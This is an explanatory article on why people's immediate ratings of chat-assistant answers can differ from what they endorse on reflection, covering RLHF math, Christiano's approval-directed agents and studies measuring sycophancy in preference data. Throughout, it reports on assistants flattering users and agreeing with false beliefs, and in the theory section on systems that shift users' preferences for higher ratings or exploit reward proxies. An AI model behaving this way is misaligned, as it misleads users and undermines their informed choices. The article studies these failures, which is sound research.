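# Immediate approval and reflective endorsement in language model assistants trained on feedback

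## How assistants learn from ratings, and what it means to endorse an answer on reflection

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Their developers train them first on a very large body of writing and then, in part, on people's judgements of their answers. People mostly give these judgements during a conversation or just after it, before anyone has acted on the answer. What a person approves of then (immediate approval) can differ from what they would approve of with more information, time to think and no pressure from the assistant (reflective endorsement). Most research on this difference is about sycophancy, meaning flattery and unwarranted agreement.

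Suppose a woman writes her brother a long message accusing him of leaving her to care for their father. She shows it to an assistant and asks whether it is fair. The assistant replies that the message is honest and measured and that she has every right to send it. She presses the thumbs-up button and sends the message, and her brother stops answering her calls. A week later she rereads it, notices that one paragraph accuses him of something she had only guessed at, and wishes the assistant had pointed that out. The company has a record of her thumbs-up but doesn't know what happened afterward.

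### How ratings shape an assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for training on such judgements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. The developer starts with a model that already answers questions, since a raw language model only continues the text it receives. The developer then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model to predict them. Finally, the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

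The comparisons work like this. An assistant picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce several different answers. A rater reads two of them and chooses the better one. The second model, which researchers call a preference model or reward model, is usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number *r* for a request and an answer. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties those numbers to the raters' choices:

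$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same model, and warns that it has well-documented problems. To fit the preference model, the developer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each choice the raters made. This pushes the score of the chosen answer up relative to that of the rejected one.

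The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave that difference unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only relative quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, explains this limit. If both answers had praised the message to the brother, the rater would have picked the better-written praise, and the comparison would have provided no information about the candid answer missing from both drafts.

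In the last step the developer trains the assistant to earn a high score without straying too far from where it started. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, here in slightly shortened notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the answer, π the assistant in training and π_ref the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers need this penalty because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". If training optimizes the score too hard, the assistant learns to give answers that score well for reasons no rater had in mind.

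When β is small, a mild preference among raters can make an assistant behave the same way almost every time. The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes a flattering answer and a candid one equally often, and that raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.4. With β at 1, an assistant that matches the exact solution flatters 60% of the time, as often as raters chose flattery. With β at 0.1, it flatters about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but the effect is in the same direction.

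*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a variant called direct preference optimisation, which uses the same objective but trains the assistant straight from the comparisons, with no separate preference model. It also notes that a single score assumes preferences never run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). In another variant, AI-generated feedback, a language model replaces the rater and compares or grades the answers, often against written criteria. The developer can then optimise the assistant much as before, but towards that model's judgements instead of people's.

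Neither formula includes how or when the rater decided. Both apply equally well to choices that took three seconds or a month, and the assistant learns to give answers that raters favor in whichever kind of choice the developer collected.

### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's own interests call for correction or restraint. An assistant that agrees with a user who believes Canberra is the capital of Australia is not being sycophantic, because the user is right.

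*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) formally distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's response and *y\** the true answer. Agreement is sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *y\** ≠ *c*, and genuine when *y* = *c* and *y\** = *c*. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so counting how often it agrees cannot separate them without checking whether the claim is true. The paper treats sycophantic praise ("You are fantastic") as a separate behaviour, which can occur whether the user's claim is right or wrong.

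The message to the brother can't be checked against a correct answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as affirming the user at the expense of independent judgement or of a correction that was due, so it can occur without a factual error. Politeness, warmth and empathy do not qualify by themselves, but unfounded praise and silence about a problem do. Under this definition, the assistant was wrong to pass over the paragraph that rested on a guess, though it could have been as kind to the sister as it liked.

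*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement, using a language model as the grader. The grader first gives each claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as *inappropriate agreement* only if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a separate error, called inappropriate pushback. The grader matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 responses, and the adjudicated labels of five experts on 92.9% of a further 99. This is good evidence that the grader applies the team's concept consistently, but it doesn't show that the team was right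 about which responses should count as inappropriate agreement. Readers are most likely to disagree about contested and value-based claims.

Another approach, used in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), is to present a model with both sides of a question, 20 times each, and record how often it agrees. This avoids labelling claims.

| Topic | Agreement with one stance | Agreement with the opposite stance |
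|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| Sugar (a "soft fact") | 90% | 73.7% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Evolution | 0% | 100% |

On evolution, the model kept the same position whatever the user said. On cats and dogs, it agreed with nearly everyone, and the study classes the topic as sycophantic because agreement exceeded 60% on both sides. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would probably be more lenient here, since they consider it appropriate to respect a genuine preference, such as liking cats. The sugar row looks worse by either standard, because two opposite factual claims cannot both deserve agreement.

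A figure for "sycophancy" means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that a single overall score shows how much a model agrees but not why, so two models with equal scores may be failing in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Before today's chat assistants existed, Paul Christiano was thinking about which kind of approval a machine should seek. He was lead author on the 2017 paper that Lambert treats as the primary reference for RLHF, and according to Filan (2021), he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In a series of essays from the mid-2010s, he asked whether people could build a capable system without giving it a goal of its own.

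His proposal appears in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website for explanatory writing, much of it on AI alignment. An agent, Arthur, works for a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule more exactly as choosing the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* good "upon reflection".

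Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give an action, without Hugh actually rating it. Because the rating is hypothetical, Christiano can imagine Hugh having assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. In one version, Arthur predicts what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano liked "a few hours" because very long reflection might change what a person cares about. The right amount of reflection remains in dispute.

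Christiano argues that Hugh should rate actions, even though he presumably cares about results, because judging an entire future would take more wisdom than anyone has, while judging an action takes only what the agent itself knows. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To train it well, the overseer only has to work out which box is the better bet on the evidence the AI had, not where the diamond is.

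Good advice sometimes turns out badly, so the sister's regret over her brother's silence does not by itself show that the assistant answered wrongly. The unsupported accusation is stronger evidence, because she could have recognized it as a guess before she sent anything if the assistant had asked about it.

Christiano later grouped approval-direction with related designs, such as systems that imitate their user, under the name *act-based agents*. Arbital's *Act based agents* describes them all as serving the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. In an example from a comment on Arbital, such an agent, told to "paint all the cars pink", would treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. It would consider both getting the cars painted and the user's dislike of large side effects.

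Christiano's main argument for these designs is that they tolerate error. Even a system with a vague understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed or manipulated, and would want to be consulted. He describes a "massive crater" around the right behaviour, made up of behaviour that is good enough and eventually leads there. He acknowledges that an act-based agent's foresight is limited to its user's, so the user has to be nearly as capable as the agent, though they can be slower. A person might take days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds.

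### Elicited and reflective preferences

Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* tries to clarify the phrase "short-term preferences", which misled many readers because it suggests impulses. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is a later training scheme of Christiano's.) On Dai's account, act-based agents serve *short-term preferences-on-reflection*. "Short-term" describes what the preference is about, such as the next step or tonight's message. "On reflection" means that the person arrives at the preference by thinking for a long time, perhaps a week for a preference about the next five minutes.

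A commenter on Dai's list explains the idea with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Its policy network proposes a next move almost immediately, which is like an unreflective short-term preference. The program then searches through many possible continuations and may choose a different move. This second choice is still only about the next move, but it is based on the search.

*Preferences-as-elicited*, by contrast, are the ones people state or reveal when asked now. A thumbs-up records this kind of preference, as does an ordinary RLHF comparison. The sister gave two verdicts on the same evening's message. She preferred the praise when she pressed the button, but after thinking it over she preferred to have heard about the guess.

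The word "preferences" is easy to misread because neighbouring fields use it differently. Christiano usually means the preferences a person would hold on reflection, while in "preference data" and "preference model" the word means the choices people make when asked. One reader of Dai's list complained that the ideal had the short name and the common failure had the long one. Christiano uses the word this way because he wants to discuss wishes such as staying in control and being well informed, and a person often cannot tell in the moment whether those wishes are being met. Flattery is similarly hard to detect, since it tends to work best on someone who does not recognise it.

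An agent that served reflective preferences would sometimes contradict its user because it predicted that the user would choose differently after more thought. Dai notes that if the agent has misjudged what the user would want on reflection, it may resist correction that the user plainly wants now. So reflective endorsement does not justify overruling people whenever an assistant predicts they would change their minds.

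Training on reflective judgements is also difficult in practice, because a developer needs real examples of them rather than hypothetical ratings. Arbital's essay on abstract approval-direction concedes that training therefore has to rely on "limited reflection", and suggests interactions of perhaps a week between people and existing AI systems. Christiano called it a big open question whether even this would leave people well enough informed. RLHF on quick ratings still trains an agent to pick what an overseer would rate highly, as he proposed, but drops most of the reflection.

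He did expect careless rating to do limited harm. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would merely become lazy, and Hugh would soon notice. That reassurance seems weaker for flattery, because a flattering answer gives the user a reason to press thumbs-up rather than complain, as they might about a lazy one.

### Overseeing the next model

Christiano intended the overseer to become more capable than an unaided human. The Arbital essay on approval-directed agents suggests, among other ways of strengthening Hugh, that Arthur could advise him or directly oversee a more powerful successor to himself. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* adds that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. In practice, Hugh would consult Arthur while rating Arthur's proposals. The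 developer would ask the real Hugh to rate only some of the proposals and train a model on his answers to stand in for him on the rest, much as a preference model does in RLHF.

Christiano expected the process to converge on what people want, provided that the early, simple overseers approve of handing over to better ones and can recognise a real improvement. An overseer that judges by immediate approval might not recognise a real improvement, because it would see a more pleasing successor as a better one.

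Versions of this plan are now part of the practical debate about AI development. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors. If one model's judgements help to train the next, a bias in the original ratings towards pleasing answers could spread to models that the first raters never saw, unless an overseer along the way recognised it as a fault.

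## Theory: why ratings and considered judgement come apart

A person can approve of an answer now and reject it later for at least four reasons. They may have lacked a fact, misjudged the answer's consequences, or enjoyed it despite knowing better, or the conversation may have changed what they care about. These reasons are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Four sources of the gap

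A rater may prefer a wrong answer because they lack a fact. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. One answer tells the user they are basically right. Another explains that muscle cannot turn into fat, though a person can lose muscle. A rater with the same misconception will tend to choose, in good faith, the answer that agrees with the user. A missing fact is the easiest cause to deal with, since the rater only has to learn it.

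A rater can also have the facts and still be wrong about what will happen. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting reply, and no single reply like it is a mistake, but weeks of them delay an honest look at the situation. A user who rates each reply highly has failed to foresee this. Hindsight feedback, a rating collected after the rater has seen the outcome, is meant to catch this kind of error.

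People's ratings can differ from their considered judgement even when they aren't mistaken about anything. Anderson and colleagues point out that people scroll through social media and eat snacks while aware that neither is good for them, and that a smoker can enjoy a cigarette and despise the habit. Similarly, a novelist who knows that her first chapter drags may still press thumbs-up when an assistant calls it gripping. More information won't change her rating, but asking her the next morning what kind of reader she wants the assistant to be might change it.

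The hardest case is an exchange that changes what the rater wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At present Bob never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure, because Bob still dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one, because he no longer does. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

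Waiting a week before asking for a rating would help when the user lacked a fact or made a wrong forecast. But Bob would, after a week, endorse more warmly what he had wanted to avoid. This is why the definition of reflective endorsement rules out pressure from the assistant.

Real cases often have several causes. The sister who sent the accusing message misjudged how her brother would react, and she probably also liked hearing that she was in the right.

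All four explanations assume that a rating expresses a preference the rater holds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online, who compared pairs of AI answers as paid raters do. In four trials each, the page asking them to justify their choice presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer shown in its place called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

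These participants could not see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons, and they had little stake in either. People rating advice about their own lives might notice more. Wu reports that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that every rater has a settled judgement that the thumbs-up button fails to record. The finding also makes reflection harder to rely on, since a person who explains a week later why they liked an answer may be making up the reason on the spot.

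### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

The gap would matter less if training only reproduced it at its original size. Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes it larger.

They consider requests in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it (*A* = 1) and those that don't (*A* = 0). A model's sycophancy is the average probability that it agrees on such requests. The exact RLHF solution weights each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where β is again the penalty weight. (Shapira and colleagues use β for its inverse.) From that solution they derive the change in agreement on a given request:

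$$P_{\text{trained}}(A=1) - P_{\text{start}}(A=1) \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so training increases agreement when the covariance is positive and reduces it when the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive when the starting model's agreeing answers have a larger weight *e*^(*r*/β), on average, than its other answers.

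Because *A* takes only two values, the same change equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and non-agreeing answers. If the starting model is confident enough to correct the user nearly every time, *p* is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

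Under light training (a large β), agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy training (a small β), a few answers with very high rewards can reverse this. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten candid answers score 0 and the rest score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and candid answers 0.5. If half of all answers agree before training, a β of 10 raises that share to about 51%, but a β of 1 lowers it to about 15%, because most answers are now the candid ones that score 5. Rare flattery with a very high score could likewise increase agreement even when candid answers have the higher average.

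Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but weights each answer according to how its reward ranks among all the answers the starting model might write. A large N therefore favours whatever is common among the highest-ranked answers.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Shapira and colleagues. Raters compare a pleasing answer with a candid one and choose the pleasing one 52.5% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of

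$$\ln\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 0.10$$

If all pleasing answers have the same score, all candid answers have a score 0.10 lower, and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a pleasing answer by *e*^(0.10/0.05) = *e*², or about 7.4. If the starting model gives pleasing answers 30% of the time, training raises the odds from 0.43 to about 3.2, and the share to about 76%.

| Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by | Share of pleasing answers after training |
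|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 98% |

At 0.05, raters who are close to indifferent get a model that gives pleasing answers three times in four. The result also depends on how often the model gave pleasing answers before training. One that started at 1% would reach about 7% at the same setting.

Shapira and colleagues' proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. In actual training, developers have limited data, and rewards vary among pleasing answers. The proofs therefore establish the direction of the effect and its mechanism, but not how sycophantic a particular product will be.

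### The proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues would subtract an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They require that the trained model agree no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, they prove, their correction gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The amount for each request is

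$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example this is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, which equals the reward gap, so the share of pleasing answers returns to 30%. It goes no lower because the correction stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what the starting model already had.

Using the correction requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Both are feasible for a question about muscle and fat but much less so for a quarrel between siblings. People often hint at a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues accept that any practical detector will be noisy and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors. They did not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N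 sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal.

### Where the tilt comes from, and how common it is

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of raters' choices in those comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, this average equals the gap. If it fits badly, the average guarantees a gap only when it exceeds a margin of error.

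The reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, so we cannot predict whether training will favour agreement or correction from how often raters side with the user by itself. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction.

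Raters might lean towards agreement because they share the user's belief, or because a supportive answer feels kinder even when they don't. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a second formal account, in which biased feedback combines with an agent whose model of human preferences is too simple to represent what people value. Such an agent can settle on the hypothesis that people reward agreement, and act on it. Both accounts involve biased feedback, but in the second the agent's model is also part of the cause.

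Shapira and colleagues tested how common the tilt is using quiz questions with a user's wrong guess attached, or with the challenge "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and corrections scored higher on the rest.

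They next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They drew N answers from a second model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, and it is a real prediction because they had measured the tilt on answers from a different model. The second model also became more sycophantic after RLHF.

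The 30–40% figure is less certain. Instructions to support the user probably produce a warmer style as well as more agreement, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. At least one question, about the model's favourite colour, has no false belief to correct. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models than the experiment did. The questions are also mostly factual, so the experiment has little bearing on cases where the user knows the truth but would rather hear something nicer.

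### Is reflective endorsement the right standard?

Considered judgement can mislead too, even if it is a better target than quick ratings, partly because it depends on luck. If an assistant recommends an operation that helps nine patients in ten, the tenth may bitterly regret following sound advice. A developer with thousands of such cases can average out the luck by comparing regret across different kinds of advice, but this can't be done with one person's regret. Averaging also doesn't reveal harms that people never discover, such as missing out on a job they would have got if the assistant had encouraged them to apply.

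An assistant can also shape what a user endorses on reflection. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries brings more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly content with this outcome, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

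Siding with the earlier self does not work in every case. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. With an assistant's encouragement he would become one, and would then hate the life. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count. Each either led to some undesirable influence or was so cautious that it left the AI unable to act in many settings.

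Philosophers have long tried to define a judgement free of ordinary human limits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite the ideal observer theories of Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt from the 1950s, which appeal to what an idealised judge would approve. They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. They object that nobody knows how to put such principles into practice.

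Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a more modest version sometimes works. If a preference changes because a person learned something or reasoned better, an assistant can reasonably aim at what they would want once informed. But people also drift, take up new ways of life, or adapt to what is available to them, and in those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. They draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to argue that someone who has adapted to an oppressive setting may sincerely endorse it. Sometimes there is also no considered preference to find. A person choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a secure one without political freedom may think for years without coming to prefer either.

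Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to judge an assistant by the standards of its role. When a choice is hard, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best, and it helps the person make an informed decision. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF partly works like this already, since developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they personally like it. On this view, the assistant should have asked the sister about her guess, however she later felt about it.

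This standard is more usable, but it still depends on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society as a whole to decide what a good assistant does, and its members would have to think that over. The rule against manipulation also needs a line between legitimate and illegitimate changes of values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious where to draw one.

A defender of reflective endorsement can distinguish a standard of rightness from a procedure for meeting it, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do elsewhere, citing Peter Railton and others. Reflective endorsement could be what makes an answer good even if developers cannot measure it or should not train on it directly. This deals with the problem of luck, because a fully informed patient would see that the advice was sound when the assistant gave it. Alice's case remains a problem, because her later self might meet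 any requirement for information and time.

People may still prefer comfort or deference to candour after they have thought about it. For example, a man whose father died last night asks an assistant whether he could have done more. A month later, he may still be glad that it comforted him instead of listing the symptoms he had missed. Other people may decide on reflection that they want an assistant to carry out instructions without comment. Anderson and colleagues call this role a concierge, and would let users choose between a concierge, a collaborator and a coach who challenges them. Any measure that treats all comfort and deference as failures will overstate the gap between ratings and considered judgement.

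Overruling people because they might later change their minds also looks paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues reply that the long-term mode they propose would be optional, would explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and would let the user overrule it. They admit that default settings and labels can still steer people.

Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether designers may set a rating aside also depends on what the rating is for. If raters are simply extending the designers' judgement to new cases, they can be wrong by the designers' standards, and the designers may overrule them freely. If ratings serve as evidence, the designers have to weigh them but may give more weight to people with relevant knowledge. If a representative group of raters has authority over how the system behaves, its decisions bind the designers to some degree, even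 when the designers disagree.

A user's thumbs-up for the wrong answer about muscle is poor evidence of the answer's quality, while her thumbs-up for kind words after a death is closer to a decision that belongs to her. Coyne grounds authority in representing the public, which a single rater does not do. A user's say over her own affairs therefore needs a different defence, which ordinary respect for people's right to run their own lives would supply.

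### What studies measure instead

Researchers cannot observe reflective endorsement directly, so they measure something that should track it. One option is *outcome utility*, or how well things went for the person after they acted on the answer. This measure reveals wrong forecasts, but it mixes luck with the quality of the answer and requires someone to decide which goals count. It can also miss comfort that a person valued for its own sake. The data are hard to get outside simulations. Anderson and colleagues favour voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, but accept that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy. Even a complete follow-up would rarely show which of many conversations affected the outcome.

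*Stated regret*, which researchers have looked for in conversations with Claude, has the advantage of coming from the person concerned. It misses people who never discover that the advice was bad, and people like Alice, whose values changed along with the assistant's behaviour. Some of those who fared worst may have stopped using the assistant and left no record. Wu's experiment also gives us reason to trust people's explanations of their regret less than the regret itself.

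In *third-party judgement*, someone other than the person the assistant might flatter grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button, because that person favours answers that match their own beliefs. Outsiders can misjudge answers too. A stranger reading the sister's message could not have known that one paragraph was a guess, and a panel that values candour might mark down the comfort that the bereaved man was glad to have.

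Researchers can also ask people about their *standing preferences*, meaning what they want from an assistant in general or before a conversation begins. A conversation cannot influence an answer given before it starts, so this measure would have recorded Bob's original wish to be left alone. But relying on it can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought and keeps encouraging those patterns. General preferences are also hard to apply to specific cases. Someone who asks for blunt criticism may not want it about a letter they have already posted. Because people's earlier preferences may be out of date and the assistant may have too much influence on their later judgements, a study has stronger evidence when it collects both and they agree than when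 it relies on only one.

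## Preference records: how far raters and preference models favour agreement

Several organisations have published large datasets in which people compared assistants' answers. Researchers can use them to check whether raters favour agreement before any training has amplified that preference.

### Anthropic's comparisons and the 2023 analysis

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. Two features concerned agreement: which answer better matched the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the user had stated or implied. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice:

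$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weights α_i come from the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. No single feature shifted the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, roughly from 50% to 56%. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

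The regression has a weakness that later work tried to fix. GPT-4 judged whether an answer matched the user's views, but not whether those views were justified. The features also covered preferences, so an answer could match the user without being sycophantic, such as one that suggests lentils to a vegetarian.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at what happens when a developer optimises answers against a preference model. They used the one behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these comparisons, and measured three behaviours:

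- warmer feedback on an argument when the user says they like it (feedback sycophancy);
- less accurate answers when the user suggests a wrong one (answer sycophancy);
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem (mimicry).

For each prompt, Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an early Claude model and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as they sampled more answers. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, even though it used the same preference model. The researchers left it to later work to explain why mimicry fell in one procedure and rose in the other. The procedures differed in starting model, prompts and algorithm, any of which could matter.

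The researchers made a second version of the preference model by starting each conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary one. So less sycophantic answers were available, but the ordinary model often scored them below more sycophantic ones.

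Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that going out in the cold with wet hair gives you a cold. For each, they prepared a persuasive answer agreeing with the user, chosen from 4,096 drafts. The Claude 2 preference model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the model may have been rewarding detail. The model usually scored corrections that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

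For each pair, five crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, so their pride was not at stake. The test mostly detected missing knowledge, and someone reading praise of their own work may be less resistant.

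### Checking whether the claim deserves agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with their grader, which checks whether a claim deserves agreement before it scores the answer. Three of the authors labelled 299 answers, and all 24 of the grader's errors were answers it marked as inappropriate agreement when most of the three had not. Its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high. Comparisons between two answers to the same request should be less affected, provided the grader is equally strict with both.

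The team applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website compared answers, usually from two different models, and voted. Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values, asked people in five countries to choose among four answers. After the team dropped conversations in which the user made no claim, 41,783 graded instances remained. The team then split each four-way choice into pairs, which gave the comparisons in the table below. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

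| Dataset | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin | How often the more agreeable answer won when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

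Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, which is true in the sense that ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. An answer can also count as "more agreeable" for something mild, such as asking a clarifying question where the other answer gently disagreed.

A small margin can still do harm. Ties pull it towards zero, and a preference model can't learn much about agreement from two equally agreeable answers. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the datasets. Even the 52.5% in Community Alignment equals the lean that was enough, in the earlier worked example, to produce a model that gives pleasing answers three times in four. But the real lean probably doesn't reflect agreement alone, since more agreeable answers may also be longer, clearer or more correct.

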